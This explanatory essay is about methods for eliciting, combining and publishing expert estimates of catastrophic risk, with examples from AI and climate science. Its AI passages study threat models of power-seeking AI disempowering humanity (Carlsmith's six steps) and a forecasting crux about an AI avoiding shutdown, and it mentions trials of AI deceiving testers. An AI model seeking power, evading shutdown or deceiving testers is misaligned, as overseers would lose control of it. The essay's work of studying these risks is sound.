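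Organisers can also ask about the human response, as Saeri and colleagues did by asking for estimates of each risk with and without pragmatic safeguards. But an expert told to assume strict new rules may infer that something alarming led governments to adopt them, and so give a higher probability of disaster. To help a government decide whether to adopt the rules, organisers have to ask what would happen if it introduced them in otherwise unchanged circumstances.

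Experts can also forecast the response itself. In the same LEAP survey, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, just after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, this did not count because Anthropic had already released the models. Such questions can be awkward to word, but someone can check the answers.

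### How a vote share became a probability

To combine LEAP's 2% and 10%, a reader needs the experts' probability of rapid progress. The survey instead asked experts what percentage of LEAP's panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose the rapid scenario over the slow and moderate ones as the best match for what had happened. In late 2025, the institute reported the result as the average expert seeing a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030.

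An expert's forecast of the share of the panel that will choose rapid progress can be far from the expert's own probability of it. Suppose one expert gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and expects 75% of the panel to choose it if it happens and 10% if it doesn't. The expected share is 15% + 8%, or 23%. A second expert gives rapid progress only a 5% chance, but expects 80% of the panel to choose it if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. The expected share is 4% + 19%, also 23%.

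Two readers pointed out the mistake, and the institute corrected its report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The institute had good reason to ask about the panel, because people may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, but anyone can count the votes and score the forecasts. However, the correction could not fix the answers of participants who had misread the question. At least one said they had, and others probably did too, since the institute's own staff confused a vote share with a probability. Asking for the probability and then the expected vote share would have made the difference obvious and still produced forecasts that could be scored.

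### Six steps to a catastrophe

Experts can also split the danger itself into steps. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, then at the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, did this for one kind of disaster, in which people permanently lose control to AI systems by 2070. He considered systems that make plans, understand how power works, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy. He estimated the probability of each step, assuming all the earlier ones had happened.

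| Step | Probability | All steps so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
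| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The last column comes from multiplying: 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 is about 5%.

The table shows which steps depend on how people respond. Carlsmith gave a 35% chance that no trillion-dollar failure would follow from the first three steps, largely because he expected smaller failures to serve as warnings and companies to have strong reasons to avoid such a costly mistake. Even after a failure that large, governments might ban some systems or agree on international rules. He points out that nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to use less nuclear power. But AI might advance too fast for anyone to learn from its failures, or careful developers might lose out to reckless ones. Someone who thinks Carlsmith underestimates governments can halve the fifth probability to 20%, which cuts the total to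 2.6%, without changing the rest of his argument.

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. The note gives only the new total, but the original steps help to explain the change. If he had only become certain that such systems would be feasible by 2070, the product would have risen to just 7.9%. To get above 10% by this calculation, he must also have raised at least one of the other probabilities. We couldn't have inferred this from a survey that recorded only "5%" and then "10%".

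The product is also very sensitive to the probability assigned to each step. When Carlsmith put in low and high values, it ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, which he attributes partly to his mood.

Critics say that multiplying a long chain of probabilities makes almost anything look unlikely. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. People hesitate to give any step a probability close to 100%, so adding steps lowers the product. Five steps at 90% each come to 59%, and ten come to 35%.

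When people estimate the chance of a later step, they may also fail to fully assume that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control, and that each of four steps toward disaster has a 90% chance if it is hard and a 10% chance if it is easy. Considered separately, each step has a 50% chance, and multiplying the four together gives 6%. The correct answer is 33%, because once one step has happened, AI is probably hard to control and the other steps are much more likely. Carlsmith's formula allows for this, but only if the person filling it in revises each answer in light of the steps before it. Touzet and colleagues find that published estimates of AI risk tend to neglect such links.

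Carlsmith discusses these problems himself. He also considers the possibility of a catastrophe that skips one of his steps, and would add a percentage point or two for it. As a check, he reduced the argument to three steps, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is weak reassurance, since he knew the earlier answer and was trying to be consistent. To test properly whether the number of steps affects the estimate, a survey could give three steps to a random half of its experts and six to the rest.

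The number of steps does not explain all the disagreement. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher who reviewed the argument, also used roughly these three steps but gave them 85%, 95% and 95%, for a total of 77%. Most of the gap between his estimate and Carlsmith's comes from whether safe systems will be much harder to build than unsafe ones and, above all, whether unsafe ones would then take control, with only a small part coming from whether the technology will exist. Soares also objected that Carlsmith's list makes disaster depend on many things happening, when survival may depend on many things going right. Even readers who share that objection can use the steps to see which questions the two men should argue about.

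### What would change their minds?

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find such points of disagreement through an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to understand why they disagree. It recruited 11 experts who were concerned about AI risk and 11 sceptics, of whom nine were superforecasters and two were experts. The participants read, forecast and debated for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

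Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The concerned group's median fell from 25% at the start to 20% at the end, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain why their estimates stayed so far apart.

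Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of these said that politicians and the public had begun to pay more attention to the danger after OpenAI released GPT-4. This made them more hopeful about the human response, but it is not evidence that AI itself is less dangerous. Without their written reasons, the lower estimates would have looked like a sign that the sceptics had partly persuaded them.

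The participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their estimates, and concentrated on those that someone could answer by 2030. The organisers illustrate a useful crux with a concerned expert who starts at 25% and sees a 20% chance that some event will happen by 2030. If it happens, the expert's estimate falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, the estimate rises to 29.7%. Weighted by their probabilities, these figures average 25%, because the expert's initial estimate already accounts for both outcomes.

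One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, would find before 2030 that an AI system could operate on its own in the outside world, including by avoiding shutdown. The organisers expected the answer to reduce the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. Even this question was hard to word. One reader of the results could not tell whether avoiding shutdown meant renting new cloud servers whenever someone switched off a copy, or breaking into secure private computing centres, which is much harder.

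Good cruxes are hard to find partly because the two groups disagreed about questions that nobody will settle by 2030, such as whether very advanced AI would commonly develop dangerous goals and whether society would respond well. The groups also started from different evidence. The sceptics began with the fact that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group began with the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics distrusted, so splitting the risk into six parts would not persuade the sceptics that anyone can estimate it.

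The groups' estimates were much closer when the organisers asked about the next thousand years and included other severe harms, such as a large fall in population or in human well-being. The sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. Several sceptics regarded a 1% chance of catastrophe as high, and one thought it should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance. If many experts agree, a panel might learn more by asking which safeguards each would support than by trying to reconcile their estimates.

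Interviews may produce better questions than organisers would think of themselves. In a related project, researchers interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters about what would change their views, and turned their responses into 75 forecasting questions. Eight other forecasters then estimated how much they would learn about the chance of extinction by 2100 from the answer to each question. On average, the questions to be answered in 2030 were nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting websites.

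### The IDEA protocol, step by step

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) applies several of these ideas to cybercrime. It starts by describing a particular attack and expressing the yearly damage as the product of four quantities: the number of attackers, the attacks each one attempts, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage from each success. In an invented example, 100 criminal groups each attempt 10 attacks a year, 2% of the attacks succeed, and each success does $1 million of damage, for a total of $20 million a year. If AI lets each group attempt 15 attacks and succeed 4% of the time, the damage triples to $60 million.

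The researchers first estimate these quantities without AI, using past incidents where they can. Then they ask how AI would change them, tying each question to a level of capability instead of a date so that experts don't have to guess when AI will reach that level. For example, they might ask an expert to assume that a certain coding task is the hardest one an AI system can reliably solve, meaning more than nine times out of ten. The expert then estimates how likely it is that a criminal group with full access to that system could develop a particular kind of malware. The expert answers again for harder and easier tasks, usually at about five levels in all.

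To collect the answers, the team uses the IDEA protocol, a version of the Delphi method whose name stands for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate. It has four stages:

1. Each expert studies the background evidence, such as incident reports and the past frequency of similar attacks, and makes estimates alone.
2. The experts discuss their estimates as a group, and superforecasters question them about their reasons.
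3. Each expert may change the original estimates in light of the discussion.
4. The organisers combine the second set of estimates.

For every quantity at every level, an expert gives four figures: a best guess, the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range. An expert might answer 30%, with a range of 15% to 50% and 80% confidence. Climate interviewers asked for the extremes before the best estimate, and an online questionnaire could easily do the same.

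The team also tested whether an expert would accept whatever numbers they were shown. Before sending 12 of the no-AI probabilities to a cybersecurity specialist, they falsified three, along with the supporting reasons. The specialist objected to all three. This is some evidence against anchoring, but it comes from a single reviewer in a field with many past cases to compare.

The method takes a lot of work. A model with 20 quantities, five levels and four figures for each would require 400 numbers from every expert, followed by a second round. Murray and colleagues leave out quantities that AI can hardly affect, but completing one model still takes experts up to a month of part-time work, and few people know both AI and the relevant kind of crime. The team also had a language model play five cybersecurity experts. Its answers followed the same trends as those of one of two human groups, which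 is not enough to show that it could replace human experts.

Each model covers one kind of attack, so the results do not add up to a total risk from AI. The method also probably underestimates risks in which a few rare events cause most of the damage, and it doesn't yet account for some obvious links, such as more criminals attempting an attack when it becomes more likely to succeed. So far, the team has tested it in depth only on cybercrime. They think it could work for loss of control over AI, but they could not start that estimate from the damage without AI, because the danger would not exist without AI.

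There is also no agreed list of the steps that would lead to loss of control. In 1975 American engineers estimated the risk of a nuclear reactor accident by tracing how failures of pumps, valves and other parts could combine. This method works when engineers can say in advance how a machine might fail. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, finds that nobody can yet do this for the most advanced AI systems, which have many uses and operate in open-ended settings. The European Union's code of practice for AI companies calls for "state of the art" risk modelling, but the report finds no agreement on what that is. Malcolm Murray, who led the work on cybercrime, is one of the report's authors.

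A panel on loss of control should therefore have each expert list the ways a disaster might happen, rather than give them all the same list of steps. Its organisers could then ask for the probability of each route, and finally for the share of the total risk that lies outside the list. If an expert's routes add up to 5%, and the expert thinks a third of the total risk lies outside the list, that expert's estimate of the total is 7.5%.

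## How should conflicting expert estimates be combined?

Suppose five experts give the chance that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 as 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%. The set is invented, but real panels disagree this much. A government that wants one number could take the mean, 13.2%, or the median, 5%. It could also average the odds. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so 10% means odds of 0.111 and 50% means odds of 1. For the geometric mean of odds, an analyst multiplies the five odds and takes the fifth root:

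(0.0010 × 0.0101 × 0.0526 × 0.1111 × 1)^(1/5) = 0.036

Odds of 0.036 correspond to a probability of about 3.5%.

### Why the experts disagree

The best rule depends on why the experts disagree. If each has a different theory of how AI will develop, exactly one theory is right, and all are equally likely to be right, then the chance of a catastrophe is the mean of their estimates, 13.2%. The expert who estimated 50% contributes 10 of those 13.2 percentage points, because that expert has a one-in-five chance of being right.

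If all five experts have read the same evidence and differ only in how strongly they think it points one way, the geometric mean of odds suits them better, because it averages the strength of the evidence as each expert sees it. If a new finding then doubles every expert's odds, the pooled odds double too, and the pooled probability rises to 6.7% whether the update comes before or after pooling. Statisticians call this property external Bayesianity. The arithmetic mean lacks it, giving 19.3% if the experts update first but 23.4% if the organisers take the mean first and then double its odds.

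Using the median limits the influence of careless extreme answers, but also of extreme answers that experts reached carefully. The median would still be 5% if the two most worried experts both said 99%.

The next table changes one expert's answer at a time.

| Rule | Original answers | Lowest answer falls to 1 in a million | Highest answer rises to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.2% | 13.2% | 21.2% |
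| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 3.5% | 0.9% | 5.3% |

The mean barely changes when an expert's estimate drops from a small risk to a tiny one, but the geometric mean of odds changes a lot. That sensitivity is a weakness if people's tiny probabilities are unreliable. Among members of the public, the median estimate of the risk of extinction caused by AI fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million when researchers changed the answer format and the examples. If some experts respond in the same way, much of the effect will show up in the geometric mean of odds.

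The choice of rule can affect the combined estimate more than a large change in the experts' views. Suppose all five experts double their odds over the next year. The geometric mean of odds rises to 6.7%, about half the 13.2% that the mean gave before the change. A reader who compared the first survey's mean with the second survey's geometric mean would wrongly conclude that the experts had become much less worried.

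For AI risk, the mean is better justified, because the concerned and sceptical forecasters who debated each other in 2023 started from different evidence and different views of how the world changes. But the mean depends heavily on which experts are included. Adding a second expert who says 50% would raise it to more than 19%.

### The case against combining

David Keith, who ran the 1995 climate interviews with Granger Morgan, thought analysts should often not combine estimates. Keith (1996), in *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?*, argued that analysts who have difficulty combining opinions should change the analysis rather than look for a better formula. He complained that too much work on climate policy was in effect a cost-benefit analysis for a "benevolent world dictator". Such an analysis needs a single probability for everything, but real governments make narrower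 decisions.

Keith's objection is strongest when experts hold different models. Suppose the 0.1% expert thinks AI will remain a tool and the 50% expert thinks it will soon pursue goals of its own. Nobody on the panel believes the mean of 13.2%, and a policy designed for it might be far too strict if the first expert is right and far too weak if the second is. According to Ha-Duong, Keith preferred to look for strategies that work under many views and can be changed later, or to use scenarios that show the range of possibilities.

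Somebody still has to decide whether to act. On a simple comparison of costs and benefits, a safeguard that would certainly prevent the catastrophe is worth buying if its cost, as a share of the loss it would avert, is smaller than the probability of the catastrophe. If it costs 0.05% of the loss, all five experts should favour it, so there is no need to combine their estimates. If it costs 8%, the experts who said 10% and 50% should favour it and the other three should oppose it. The mean of the five estimates is above 8%, which supports buying the safeguard, but the median and the geometric mean of odds are below 8%.

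A government that refuses to combine the estimates in the second case still relies on some view of the risk, even if it does nothing. Ha-Duong warns that policymakers who receive conflicting opinions tend to focus on the ones that suit their interests, and an explicit rule for combining opinions makes that harder to hide. Keith's advice therefore works well as a first step, and analysts need to combine the estimates only if the disagreement affects the decision.

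### Weighting experts by their record

All the rules so far give the five experts equal weight. The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed a method, which he calls the classical model, that gives more weight to experts who are good at judging their own uncertainty. He describes how it works in *Numbers* (Cooke 2024).

For every uncertain quantity, each expert gives three figures that they think the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance, respectively, of falling below. They also do this for about ten calibration questions from the same field, whose answers the organisers know, or soon will, but the experts do not.

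The three figures divide the possible values into four intervals. Over many questions, 5% of the true values should fall in a well-calibrated expert's lowest interval, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the highest. The statistical accuracy score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would, by chance, miss these percentages by at least as much as this expert did. A second score, informativeness, measures how narrow the expert's ranges are. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if the accuracy score falls below a threshold. The scoring is designed so that experts maximize their expected weight by stating their true beliefs.

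Here are three invented experts who have each answered ten questions.

| Expert | True values in the four intervals, lowest to highest | Statistical accuracy | Informativeness | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 5, 4, 1 | 0.68 | 1 | 52% |
| B | 1, 4, 3, 2 | 0.31 | 2 | 48% |
| C | 4, 1, 1, 4 | 0.000005 | 3 | 0% |

Expert B missed more often than Expert A but gave more precise ranges, so the two get similar weights. Expert C gave the most precise ranges, but eight of the ten true values fell outside them, which is too many for any amount of precision to offset.

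Between 2006 and 2018, Cooke and other researchers used the method in 49 commissioned studies with 530 experts. About three-quarters of the experts failed a test of their accuracy at the standard 5% significance level.

In a study for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The answer was 200, but the average of their best guesses was 553. Combining their full ranges with equal weights gave a central estimate of 286, with a 90% range from 1 to 4,769. Weighting the experts by performance gave 230, with a range from 60 to 350.

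Cooke chose that example to illustrate the method, so it is weak evidence that weighting usually helps. A better test is to check whether some experts are really more accurate than others or just luckier. For each of 49 studies, the researchers shuffled the answers among the panel members 1,000 times. If the differences were luck, the real panel's best expert should have beaten the typical best expert from the shuffled panels in about half of the studies. This happened in 37, and the probability of 37 or more by luck alone was 0.00024.

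Cooke also found that averaging best guesses can produce very large errors. Over 570 questions, the average error was 1,472 times the true value, almost all of it from a single question about how much magma the Earth produces. This problem does not carry over to the five AI estimates, because a probability cannot exceed 100%.

### Ice sheets and artificial intelligence

Cooke's method has had a large effect on estimates of sea-level rise. Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019) used it in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* to estimate how much melting ice in Greenland and Antarctica will raise the sea. They asked experts about each physical process separately. One question, reprinted in *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks*, concerned Greenland in a world 5°C warmer by 2100. Experts gave their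 three figures, in millimetres of sea level, for each of snow build-up, meltwater run-off and ice discharge.

Under high emissions, the experts' weighted and combined estimates gave a median ice-sheet contribution to sea-level rise of 49 centimetres by 2100, compared with 19 in the IPCC's 2013 assessment. The upper end of the likely range was 102 centimetres, compared with 35. With 5°C of warming, the experts saw a 5% chance that the ice sheets would add more than 7.5 metres by 2200. Bamber and colleagues found that allowing for links between the processes, which could all raise sea level at the same time, increased the estimates by roughly 15%. They advised planners to consider a total rise of more than 2 metres this century.

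Nobody can yet check those figures, and a good score on calibration questions doesn't show how the answers should be combined. Hylke de Vries and Roderik van de Wal proposed a different way to combine the judgments from an earlier ice-sheet study by two of the same researchers. Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016) defended the original approach in *A commentary on "how to interpret expert judgment assessments"*.

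Organisers could ask experts many calibration questions about AI, such as how a new system will score on a test, how much computing power was used to train it, or what share of companies will adopt it. But these questions are about how fast AI will advance and spread, while much of the disagreement about catastrophe is about whether advanced AI will be dangerous and how people will respond. An expert who predicts test scores very well may know little about either.

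Questions about unpublished safety experiments would be better. An organiser could ask experts in what share of trials a new AI system tried to deceive its testers, and collect their answers before the results came out. Experts who predicted such results well would have shown some relevant knowledge. But a laboratory trial is very different from a global catastrophe, and AI researchers have no theory comparable to the physics of glaciers to connect the two. The classical model also mostly scores ranges for quantities, and a good record on those is little help in deciding whether to believe a 1% or a 10% chance of something that has never happened.

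Calibration could therefore change the pooled estimate greatly without making it more accurate. If only the experts who said 1%, 10% and 50% passed the test, their equally weighted average would be about 20%. If only those who said 0.1%, 1% and 5% passed, it would be about 2%.

### What the 2022 forecasters got right

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament offers a partial test. Its participants made both short-term and long-term forecasts in 2022, and 38 of the 172 questions had answers by 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the superforecasters with the specialists in each subject. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcomes of four questions about AI.

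| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Both were also too optimistic about green technology, where the specialists were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the specialists' was $3.50. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

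Weighting people by their accuracy on the AI questions would give more influence to the specialists, whose estimates of extinction from AI were higher than the superforecasters'. Weighting them by their accuracy on the hydrogen questions would have the opposite effect. The AI questions are more relevant, but all four depended on whether AI would advance faster than most people expected, so together they are little more than one test. A forecaster who always expects rapid progress would have done well on all of them, even without any insight into AI.

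The Forecasting Research Institute also checked whether the more accurate forecasters held different views about long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Weighting the participants by their overall accuracy would therefore not have moved the combined estimate consistently up or down. Some of the long-term estimates may still be better than others, but three years of short-term results are not enough to tell which.

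The results offer some support for taking medians. The median forecast was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation. Individual forecasters did not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the existing trend. Many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, which favoured both formulas. Assuming no change would also produce correct forecasts about human extinction until extinction occurred.

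### Keeping ignorance visible

A single pooled probability does not show how much the experts don't know. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends two further measures. Belief is the weight of the evidence for a claim, and plausibility is one minus the weight of the evidence against it.

Lohn explains belief and plausibility with a six-sided die. You have seen three of its faces, one with a star and two blank, and the other three are hidden. Your belief that a star will come up is 1/6, because you know of only one star. The plausibility is 4/6, because the three hidden faces might also have stars. If you had to give a probability, you might say 1/3, the share of stars among the faces you have seen. The gap between belief and plausibility, 3/6, is your ignorance.

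If you turn over one more face and it has a star, belief rises to 2/6 and plausibility stays at 4/6. If it is blank, belief stays at 1/6 and plausibility falls to 3/6. Either way, the gap between them shrinks to 2/6, which shows that you have learned something. The probability rises to 1/2 with a star and falls to 1/4 with a blank, but neither figure shows how many faces are still hidden.

Ha-Duong had applied the same mathematics to the 16 climate experts whom Morgan and Keith interviewed. Averaging gives more weight to views that more experts hold, and Ha-Duong objected that a scientific theory should be judged on its merits. Ha-Duong instead sorted the experts into four schools of thought, based on the shapes of their probability curves. Three experts thought both cooling and very strong warming were possible. Four ruled out cooling but not very strong warming, and eight ruled out both.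 Expert 5, who was certain that climate sensitivity was below 1.5°C, was the only member of the fourth school.

Ha-Duong combined opinions within each school using a cautious rule that avoids counting shared evidence twice. Across schools, Ha-Duong assumed that at least one school was right, so any value that any school considered possible stayed possible in the combined estimate.

| | Below 1.5°C | 1.5–4.5°C | Above 4.5°C |
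|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability | 23% | 65% | 11% |
| Belief, using schools | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Plausibility, using schools | 100% | 100% | 61% |

Averaging the expert estimates makes a sensitivity above 4.5°C look unlikely. If the estimates are instead separated by school of thought, such a value remains quite plausible, though no evidence firmly supports it. Separating them gives a fairer picture of a scientific dispute but a much less useful one, because a reader learns only that the experts had ruled out almost nothing. The average also looks better in hindsight, since the IPCC's current likely range lies entirely between 1.5 and 4.5°C.

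The result also depends on how the analyst groups the experts into schools. When Ha-Duong merged the first two schools, the plausibility of a sensitivity above 4.5°C fell from 61% to 15%. Ha-Duong suggested better ways to identify the schools, such as studying who publishes with whom and asking the experts themselves.

The five AI estimates show the same problem. Ha-Duong's method first turns each probability into a vaguer statement. An expert who gives a catastrophe a 10% chance gives its absence a 90% chance, a difference of 80 percentage points. The method counts those 80 points as evidence against the catastrophe and the remaining 20 as ignorance, so the catastrophe's plausibility is 20%, twice the stated probability. In the same way, 0.1% becomes 0.2%, 5% becomes 10% and 50% becomes 100%.

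Suppose the experts who said 0.1% and 1% form one school and the other three form another. Within a school, the cautious rule keeps the strongest evidence against a catastrophe, which gives plausibilities of 0.2% and 10%. The chance that at least one school leaves the catastrophe open is then

1 − (1 − 0.002) × (1 − 0.10) = 10.2%

If the expert who said 50% forms a third school, the plausibility jumps to 100%. Nobody has changed their estimate.

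### What a 25% chance might mean

Lohn would have experts describe their view of AI risk with three numbers that add up to 1: the strength of the evidence for a catastrophe, the strength of the evidence against it, and ignorance. The probability is the first number divided by the sum of the first two. Here are two very different ways to reach 25%:

- [0.25, 0.75, 0] means that the expert has no ignorance. Belief, plausibility and probability are all 25%.
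- [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] means that the expert knows almost nothing. Belief is 0.1% and plausibility is 99.7%, but the probability is still 0.001 / 0.004, or 25%.

The distinction might explain part of the gap between the concerned forecasters and the sceptics of 2023, who started with medians of 25% and 0.1%. Lohn points out that both groups could see equally strong evidence for a catastrophe. The sceptics' numbers might be [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group's [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. They would then disagree about the evidence against a catastrophe and how much remains unknown. Nobody asked the two groups for these numbers, so this is only a possibility.

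The three numbers can give very different probabilities, depending on the formula used to convert them back. Lohn's formula leaves out the number for ignorance. Another standard formula, which Ha-Duong describes, divides ignorance equally among the possible outcomes. For [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] it gives 0.001 + 0.498, or about 50%, twice Lohn's figure. If an analyst splits "no catastrophe" into "AI causes no harm" and "AI causes limited harm", this formula divides ignorance three ways, and the chance of a catastrophe falls to about 33%. A government choosing a policy would need to know which formula to use, but could not determine that from the evidence.

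Combining several experts' estimates makes the problem worse. Lohn explains two common rules for combining independent evidence. Dempster's rule multiplies the experts' numbers together, discards the contradictions and scales up what is left. Yager's rule counts the contradictions as ignorance. Anyone applying either rule must first decide what the experts meant, because an expert who says 10% may mean that the other 90% is evidence against a catastrophe or that it is ignorance. The table applies the rules to the five invented estimates.

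| Meaning of the remainder | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence against | Dempster | 1 in 17 million | 1 in 17 million |
| Evidence against | Yager | Almost 0 | 58% |
| Ignorance | Either | 58% | 100% |

The figure of 1 in 17 million is far below the panel's lowest estimate because Dempster's rule treats four of the experts as independent sources, each with new evidence that no catastrophe will happen. When the rest of each expert's probability counts as ignorance instead, the rule treats all five as independent sources of evidence for a catastrophe, and the resulting belief of 58% is higher than any of their estimates.

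AI experts have mostly read the same papers, so neither rule suits them well. For experts who share their evidence, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling. With equal weights and no ignorance, it is the same as the geometric mean of odds and gives 3.5% again. It also keeps ignorance from shrinking for no reason. In one of Lohn's examples, two experts each put their ignorance at 70%. Their combined ignorance is 50% under Dempster's rule but stays at 70% under logarithmic pooling.

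Dempster's rule can also produce absurd results when experts conflict. Suppose one expert gives a 90% chance that climate sensitivity is 2°C and a 10% chance that it is 3°C, while another gives 90% to 4°C and 10% to 3°C. The rule discards everything they disagree about, so 3°C gets a probability of 100%, even though both experts considered it unlikely. The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh pointed out this paradox in 1979, and it resembles the "Twin Peaks" problem that Marvel and Webb describe. Ha-Duong shows that treating each expert as only 80% reliable reduces the weight on 3°C to about 10%, but someone has to choose that reliability figure.

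Ha-Duong's own method failed in a different way when applied directly to the experts' probabilities instead of the vaguer statements. Members of the larger schools contradicted one another so much that their opinions nearly cancelled out. This did not happen to Expert 5, who was the only member of a school. The method ended with a 79% belief that climate sensitivity was below 1.5°C, which is almost certainly wrong.

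Cooke objects, more basically, that many alternatives to probability have no foundation. He wants any measure of uncertainty to have a definite, testable meaning. An expert who gives a 25% probability should accept a bet at odds better than three to one, and the results of many such bets would show whether the expert is reliable. If the expert instead gives a belief of 0.1% and a plausibility of 99.7%, it is unclear which bets they should accept. Lohn concedes that experts have had more practice with probabilities and that their statements about evidence deserve as much scepticism as their probabilities do.

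High plausibility can also mislead. Lohn expects that ignorance about AI may produce alarmingly high plausibility figures and lead to stronger policies. But almost any disaster that nobody has studied is highly plausible in this sense, and so is AI preventing one. A government that acted on plausibility alone could not tell which dangers to deal with first.

These objections apply mostly to the calculations. They are much weaker against Lohn's practical suggestion, which is to keep asking experts for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. The extra answers could show whether an expert whose estimate stays at 5% has learned anything. If the three numbers have gone from [0.005, 0.095, 0.9] to [0.04, 0.76, 0.2], the expert now claims to know far more than before, and a reader can ask what the new evidence is.

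## How should an expert panel publish and revise an estimate?

After collecting its members' probabilities and reasons, a panel can work toward one figure that everyone accepts, as the IPCC does, or publish each member's answer, as Morgan and Keith did with their 16 climate experts. This choice affects how easily the panel can change its estimate later.

### One voice or several

The main argument for an agreed figure is that it carries authority. In the late 1980s, studies contradicted one another about the causes and seriousness of climate change, and governments wanted a common basis for negotiation. The IPCC's first assessment gave them one in 1990, and two years later they signed the UN climate convention. *Scientific Consensus-seeking* (De Pryck and Hulme, 2022) quotes the foreword to that assessment, which called it authoritative even though it could not accommodate "a minority of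 opinions". An agreed figure also makes it harder for a government to pick whichever expert suits it.

Agreement among experts is a sign of knowledge only under certain conditions. De Pryck and Hulme discuss three that the philosopher Boaz Miller proposed: the experts share standards of evidence, separate lines of evidence converge, and the experts come from varied social backgrounds. Research on climate sensitivity met the first two fairly well by 2021, but a panel on AI catastrophe would struggle to meet either. The concerned and sceptical forecasters who debated each other in 2023 did not agree on how much weight to give theoretical arguments.

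Pressure to agree can also lead a panel to agree too early. The IPCC's rules allow minority reports on its summaries for policymakers, but members rarely use them. Critics of consensus point out that courts and parliaments decide by majority vote, and that their decisions carry authority even when some members dissent.

Van der Sluijs and colleagues acknowledge in their 2010 article that publishing every disagreement can draw so much attention to minority views that people forget what most scientists accept. They still favour more openness, partly because of what happened in the Netherlands. For 20 years, whenever members of parliament asked about scientific uncertainty, the government referred them to the IPCC's reports. Opponents of climate policy learned that the best way to fight it was to attack the science.

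### The ice that the 2007 range left out

In 2007 the IPCC's summary for policymakers projected a sea-level rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. The figures came mainly from models of expanding seawater, melting mountain glaciers and a gradual response from the ice sheets. They left out the chance that ice in Greenland and West Antarctica would flow into the sea much faster, although West Antarctica alone holds enough ice to raise the sea by about 5 metres. Scientists had seen this happen on a smaller scale in 2002, when Antarctica's Larsen B ice shelf collapsed and the glaciers behind it sped up. No ice-sheet model could reproduce the collapse or the faster flow that followed.

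Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007), in *The Limits of Consensus*, made this their main example of how a panel's search for agreement can mislead governments. In the extracts that Grist published, they point out that the new range was narrower than the 2001 range and that its upper end was lower. The range had narrowed even though scientists had become less sure about the ice sheets.

Susan Solomon, who had co-chaired the IPCC group responsible, and her colleagues replied in *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008) that the criticism was misleading. The summary's text warned that larger values were possible and that scientists understood the ice too poorly to give an upper limit. In *Response* (2008), Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues answered that readers notice the numbers in a table and often ignore the qualifications. People were already citing 59 centimetres as the maximum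 without caveat.

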